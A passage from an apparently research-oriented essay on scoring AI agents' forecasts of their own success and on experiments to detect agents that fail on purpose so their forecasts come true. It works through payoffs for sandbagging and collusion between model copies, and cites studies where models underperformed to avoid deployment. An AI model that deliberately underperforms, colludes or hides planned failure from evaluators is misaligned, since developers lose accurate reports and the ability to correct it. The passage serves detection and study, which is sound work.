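−[(q₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)] + [(q₂ − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (q₂ − p)² − (q₁ − p)²

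The term p(1 − p), which made predictable outcomes attractive, appears in both scores and cancels. Only the difference in accuracy remains.

The user also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the user believes the more favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that then looks best. In the table, both forecasters honestly give the quick fix 10%.

| Forecaster 1 on the rewrite | Forecaster 2 on the rewrite | User chooses | Expected payment to 1 | Expected payment to 2 |
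|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Rewrite | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | Rewrite | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 5% | 5% | Quick fix | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster understates the rewrite's chance of success, it loses 0.30 and the decision doesn't change. If both understate it, the user chooses the quick fix, but either forecaster could then gain 0.30 by reporting honestly. A forecaster that exaggerates the quick fix's chance of success to 90% gets it chosen, but then loses 0.64 to a rival that reports honestly.

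An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster could improve its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the user chooses the best plan and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all plans, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The forecasts for rejected plans are less reliable because they aren't scored, so a forecaster gains nothing by either lying or being careful. If the user sometimes picks at random among the acceptable plans, forecasters benefit from being honest about all of those plans.

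Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded the model for influencing the user's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became more accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving early. With it, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. The competing forecasts came from the same network, either as identical copies or with random parts switched off, so the method doesn't require training two models. The method has not yet shown the same benefit outside this simulation, and Hudson names more complex environments as the next step.

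The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. If one forecaster could predict which rewrites would work while its rival could only give each a 60% chance, it would gain 0.24 on average whenever the user chose a rewrite. It would then have a reason to promote rewrites even when another plan was better. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model.

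However, using two copies of one model makes it harder to trust the assumption that the forecasters don't collude. If both falsely give the rewrite a 5% chance of success, neither loses any reward. They are penalized for the shared lie only if one of them gives a more accurate forecast. Forecasters that each pursue their own reward have a reason to do that, but two copies of a model that had learned some other goal might not.

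### One model to recommend, another to predict

A reply in an online discussion of Hudson's proposal suggests a simpler arrangement. One model recommends a plan and is rewarded in proportion to how well it turns out. A second model sees the recommendation and forecasts the result, and is rewarded under a proper scoring rule. In the example, the recommender's expected reward is 0.6 for the rewrite and 0.1 for the quick fix, so it recommends the rewrite. The predictor can no longer affect that choice, so its best forecast is 60%. This works even if the two models have different information.

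The order matters because if the predictor made its forecasts first and the recommender relied on them, the predictor would again have an incentive to understate the rewrite's chance of success.

Hudson objects to paying for results because the user has to specify how much each possible outcome is worth, which is often difficult. According to the reply, the user only has to judge the one outcome that occurs, whereas under Hudson's method the user has to compare whole sets of probabilities. For a coding task with a fixed set of tests, the objection matters little, because the developer has already decided that a pass is worth R and a failure is worth nothing.

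The simpler arrangement also applies directly to an agent that does the work. The worker is a recommender that acts on its own recommendation, and the forecaster is a predictor that makes its forecast once the patch is final. Hudson's method is useful earlier, when several forecasters advise on which plan the worker should try and none of them will carry it out.

Using the zero-sum payment for the worker's own forecast would be a mistake, because it can strengthen the incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose the worker competes with an outside forecaster that sees only the bug report and gives a 70% chance of success. If the worker makes an honest attempt and also forecasts 70%, its expected payment is 0. If it submits an empty patch and forecasts 0%, its squared error is 0 and the outside forecaster's is 0.49, so it gains 0.49. If it were paid only for its own accuracy, it would gain just 0.21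 by failing. If the outside forecaster could read the patch, both would forecast 0% and the worker would gain nothing by failing, but it would still need a task reward to have a reason to succeed.

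## Testing whether a forecast caused a failure

Calibration measures can't reveal a failure caused by a forecast, because an agent that fails every task and forecasts 0% gets a perfect score. They also miss partial failure. Suppose a coding agent passes 60% of its tasks and always forecasts 60%. If it starts to abandon half its tasks at random, forecasting 0% for those, and handles the rest as before, its pass rate falls to 30% but its forecasts remain perfectly calibrated.

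| Agent | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task, forecasts 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Abandons half with a forecast of 0%, forecasts 60% on the rest | 30% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Abandons every task, forecasts 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

AUROC rises in the second row because the forecasts now separate abandoned tasks from real attempts, although they predict no better than before which real attempts will pass. The ratio Hathidara reports, an agent's success rate at its most confident steps divided by its average success rate, can mislead in the same way. For the agent in the second row, it rises from 1 to 2 only because the average has halved. Hathidara used the ratio on recorded attempts, where the agent couldn't inflate it by failing.

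In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang and colleagues use "aware failure" for a failure that the agent predicted, and they count it as calibrated. A failure that the forecast caused gets the same label. Suppose one agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and predicts 32 of its 40 failures, while another passes 40 and predicts 52 of its 60 failures. If both predict success on every task they pass, both forecast correctly on 92% of tasks.

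A developer therefore has to report success rates alongside calibration, and compare those rates with what the agent would have achieved without the forecast or without the reward for it. There are four ways to make that comparison.

### Randomising the request for a forecast

The simplest experiment is to ask the agent for a forecast on a random half of the tasks. The two halves should be equally hard on average, so any difference in success beyond chance comes from the request.

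Detecting a small effect requires many tasks. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 1,500 tasks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 55% (80% power). With 500 tasks in each half, the smallest fall detectable with the same power is about nine percentage points, and with 100 it is about 19.

Running every task both with and without a forecast requires fewer runs than assigning each task to one condition, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If 10% of tasks pass only without a forecast and 5% pass only with one, about 470 tasks, each run twice, are enough to detect the difference.

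This experiment can miss an induced failure, because an agent that training has taught to give up in general will give up whether or not the system asks for a forecast. If the system asks after the submission is locked, the developer has to randomise whether the agent expects the request, because a surprise request at that point can't affect the patch.

Asking for a forecast can also lower success when the agent has no incentive to fail. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on correctness lost three points of accuracy when it had to state its confidence. A developer can allow for this by running the same experiment on an agent trained without a forecast reward. If asking for a forecast lowers the forecast-trained agent's success rate by eight points and the other agent's by three, the remaining five points need another explanation.

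*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 30 models on eight classification tasks with and without a request for a confidence score. For models without instruction training, average accuracy was 0.405 in both cases, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Accuracy didn't change significantly for the instruction-trained models either. But the models gave a short answer before stating their confidence, so the stated number couldn't influence the answer. The researchers also didn't train the models to forecast.

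### Removing predictions from a research agent

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested an agent that writes programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. In each round, the agent forms a hypothesis, predicts a range for the program's score, writes the code and compares the score with its prediction. In an experiment registered in August 2026, Smith removed parts of this procedure to see which ones helped. Smith ran each version ten times, with 15 rounds per run.

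In the five versions that kept the prediction step, scores fell inside the predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time. In four of them, most misses fell below the range, so the agents were usually too optimistic. The 32% came from the version that no longer compared its predictions with the results. Predictions didn't improve during a run in any version.

Removing the prediction step did not lower scores. The average best score after 15 rounds was 0.843 without it and 0.794 with the full procedure. That difference of 0.049 is below the 0.063 that Smith calculates is the smallest reliably detectable with ten runs per version, so the experiment doesn't establish that predicting did harm. The version without predictions also left out the agent's notes on what was blocking its progress, which could account for some of the difference.

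This evidence applies only to forecasts that earn no reward. Smith didn't train the model or reward it for accurate predictions, so the agent had no incentive to write a worse program to match a low prediction. The experiment tests whether making a prediction helps or hinders the work, but not whether rewarding accuracy would lead an agent to fail.

Smith doubts that scoring the predictions would improve them, and warns that the agent could get better at predicting its scores without writing better programs. Smith didn't test this, but one run showed a similar problem with the benchmark used during the search. As the agent optimised its program for that benchmark, the program's score on separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

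### Inserting a forecast before the work

A developer can also write a forecast into the agent's context before it starts, such as "I have a 10% chance of fixing this bug", and choose the number at random. The success rate after each number estimates f(q), the chance of success after a forecast of q. The number must be random because an agent tends to make low forecasts for hard bugs, which it would often fail to fix anyway.

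Suppose the agent passes 33% of tasks after a forecast of 10% and 53% after a forecast of 90%. The success rate rises by 20 points as the forecast rises by 80, so the average slope, which is the influence α in Chan's formula, is 0.25. Detecting an influence this strong would take fewer than 100 tasks per forecast, but detecting an influence of 0.05 would take about 2,400. The developer should also test forecasts in between, because f may be flat over most of its range and steep in one place.

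The main difficulty is that inserted text can affect the work for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt to questions. Accuracy was 7% lower after very confident wording than after doubtful wording. In a common training dataset, doubtful phrases tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites and confident ones in questions, so the models may have been imitating familiar text.

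*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) reports that encouraging, provocative and critical remarks all improved the results of several older models on most tasks, even though encouragement raised the models' stated belief in their own ability and criticism lowered it. A neutral control sentence is also hard to find. In the study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues tried praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, on three of the models, and all three kinds of remark raised the models' stated confidence.

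Keeping the sentence identical and changing only the number avoids most of these problems. But a forecast of 90% on a hopeless bug may still look out of place, and the agent may ignore it or react to the mismatch. A developer can avoid this by using forecasts that the agent gave in other attempts at the same task. Those forecasts cover a narrower range, so the experiment needs more tasks.

A low forecast might also affect whether the agent tries at all, rather than how well it works. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned from reactions written by someone who feels incapable, and the other from those of someone who feels capable. The training data contained no factual questions.

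The "incapable" versions were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions and 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after being told an answer was wrong. Stating the belief in the prompt, without any training, had both effects in three of the four models tested. Wu and colleagues didn't use numerical forecasts or reward accuracy, but their results suggest that a written statement of low ability can make a model give up. An experiment that forced the agent to submit a serious attempt could miss this effect.

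Researchers can also change a model's confidence without changing its text. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) shifted the internal activations of LLaDA-8B while it answered 200 maths problems with noise added to the wording. The shift changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answers, but not how many it got right. With only 200 problems, the experiment could have missed a small effect. LLaDA-8B is also a diffusion model, which doesn't write strictly from left to right, so the result may not carry over to most coding agents.

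### Training a matched control

To detect an agent that has learned to fail regardless of what is in its context, a developer has to train a second agent without the forecast reward and compare the two. Randomising the request or inserting a forecast can't reveal this kind of failure. Everything else about the two agents should match, including the starting model, the tasks, the task reward and the number of training steps. The second agent should also state forecasts, so that both agents do the same extra work.

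Hathidara's control for the household tasks was close to this. The control model still earned a small reward for stating its confidence in the right format, but none for stating it accurately. Comparisons of RLCR with correctness-only training also measure how the forecast reward affects accuracy.

Two training runs with identical settings rarely produce equally good agents, which makes a single comparison unreliable. If success rates typically vary by 1.5 points from run to run, detecting a three-point loss takes five or six runs of each kind. Testing one pair of agents on thousands of extra tasks doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the difference between those two agents.

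A lower success rate could also mean that learning to forecast distracted the agent from learning the task. A third agent can help separate the two explanations. It would be rewarded for how well each forecast matched the result of a different task, chosen at random. This agent would still train on a forecast reward, but failing on purpose wouldn't make its forecasts more accurate. If its success rate fell as much as that of the agent with the real forecast reward, distraction would be the more likely cause.

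The pattern of losses may also help identify the cause. With λ at twice R, for example, an agent that responds to the incentive should lose most of its successes on tasks it would otherwise solve less than half the time. There is no obvious reason why losses from distraction would stop at the same boundary. Tan and colleagues' results fit the pattern expected from the incentive on HotpotQA-Modified, but less well on other data.

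This check requires comparing the agents task by task, which can mislead. Suppose both agents have a 50% chance of solving each task. If the developer looks only at tasks that the control solved on one attempt, the other agent will fail about half of them by chance. The developer should use one set of the control's attempts to sort tasks by difficulty and a fresh set to compare success rates.

Results on individual tasks can mislead. If two agents each attempt every task eight times, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, their totals will still differ by six or more (seven successes against one, for example) on about four tasks in every thousand. A few such tasks therefore don't show that the forecast reward caused any failures.

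A developer can also compare how long the two agents work, how many commands they run and whether they test their patches. Shrinking responses were an early sign of trouble in Li and colleagues' experiment. But an agent that has become better at recognising hopeless tasks will also stop sooner, so short attempts are a warning sign only on tasks that the control can solve.

### Retrying tasks with low forecasts

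Retrying tasks without a forecast can show whether the agent could have done the work. Suppose an agent forecasts a 5% chance of success before starting each of 200 bug fixes, then fixes 10 of the bugs, as forecast. The developer reruns all 200 without asking for a forecast. If the forecasts had no influence, about 10 should pass. If 80 pass, writing the forecasts probably caused many of the failures in the first run.

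The developer should retry all the bugs with low forecasts, including those the agent fixed. Some failures that the forecast didn't cause will pass on a retry by luck. An agent with a 20% chance of fixing a bug has a 67% chance of fixing it at least once in five retries, so a single success doesn't show that the forecast caused the first failure. Retrying only the failures can also make an underconfident forecast look like a harmful one. If the agent forecasts 5% but fixes 40% of the bugs, many of its failures will pass on a retry even though the forecasts did no harm.

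Late forecasts need a different comparison, because they describe one finished patch. An agent that usually fixes a bug may write a bad patch, recognise it and honestly forecast a 5% chance of success, even though a fresh attempt would often succeed. The test should therefore check whether the agent writes such patches more often than the control does.

If the agent has learned to give up in general, it will also give up on the retry. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it began giving up, can show that the model could once do the task. But the model may since have lost that ability for ordinary reasons, as Damani and colleagues suspect happened in one of their variants. A control with the same amount of training is therefore better evidence than the checkpoint alone.

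Another option is to stop the agent from declining the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version on questions that both could answer. When that option was removed, their scores differed by no more than 2.2 points. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to reject empty patches and ask for its best attempt.

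The retry prompt mustn't help with the task itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies this condition to models trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, until they receive a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more, in a statistically significant paired comparison, without giving any information about how to solve the task. "Submit your best patch" gives no such information, but "check what happens when the list is empty" could help even an honest agent.

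### Signs of avoidance in the answers

Psychologists can detect some deliberate failures without a retry. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes tests in which a person has to choose an answer even when unsure. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 10, so a person who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

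When told to underperform, the small language models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. A model that does this can score close to chance, as if it didn't know the answers, but the pattern of its choices can still reveal that it is underperforming deliberately.

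Coding tasks have no comparable chance score, because random text almost never passes a set of tests. An empty patch fails whether or not the agent could have fixed the bug. A developer can instead look for patterns in the failures, such as repeated refusals with nearly identical wording, and then use the control to check whether the agent could have solved those tasks.

### Combining the tests

Different causes of failure should produce different results:

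| Likely cause | Randomised request | Inserted low forecast | Control without forecast reward | Retry without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a low forecast weakens the work | Success falls when asked | Success falls | Does better if the reward made low forecasts more common | Success rises |
| Training taught the agent to give up | Little or no change | Little or no change | Does better | Still fails |
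| The task is too hard for the agent | No change | No change | Also fails | Still fails |

The table assumes that the agent forecasts early and that there are enough tasks to detect a difference. An agent can have more than one of these problems at once.

No published study appears to have taken an agent trained on a forecast reward and randomised the forecast request, inserted forecasts or retried low-forecast tasks. Researchers have compared such agents with controls, but they report averages over whole datasets. The search agents trained by Xuan and colleagues would be good ones to test first, because most of those trained with λ set to 1 were less accurate than their controls. Asking one of them and its control the same questions repeatedly, with "I don't know" ruled out, could show whether the forecast-trained agent had lost the ability to find the answers or had only stopped trying.

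### Looking for a plan

These comparisons can show that a forecast or its reward caused a failure, but not that the agent planned it. To test for planning, a developer can ask for a forecast every time and vary whether the instructions mention that accurate forecasts earn a reward. If the agent fails more often when the instructions mention the reward, it is responding to the incentive it was told about.

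*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar experiment on sandbagging. As in one of the confession tests, researchers told a model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model scored lower than it did without being told this, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A coding agent's reasoning might reveal a plan to fail in the same way, but the agent could also have such a plan without mentioning the reward in its reasoning.

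A planned failure is also easier to hide if the agent knows its own abilities. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a particular low score has to know which questions it would get right. An overconfident model would score well below its target, and the researchers expect evaluators to notice. An agent trained to forecast its own success accurately could come closer to its target.
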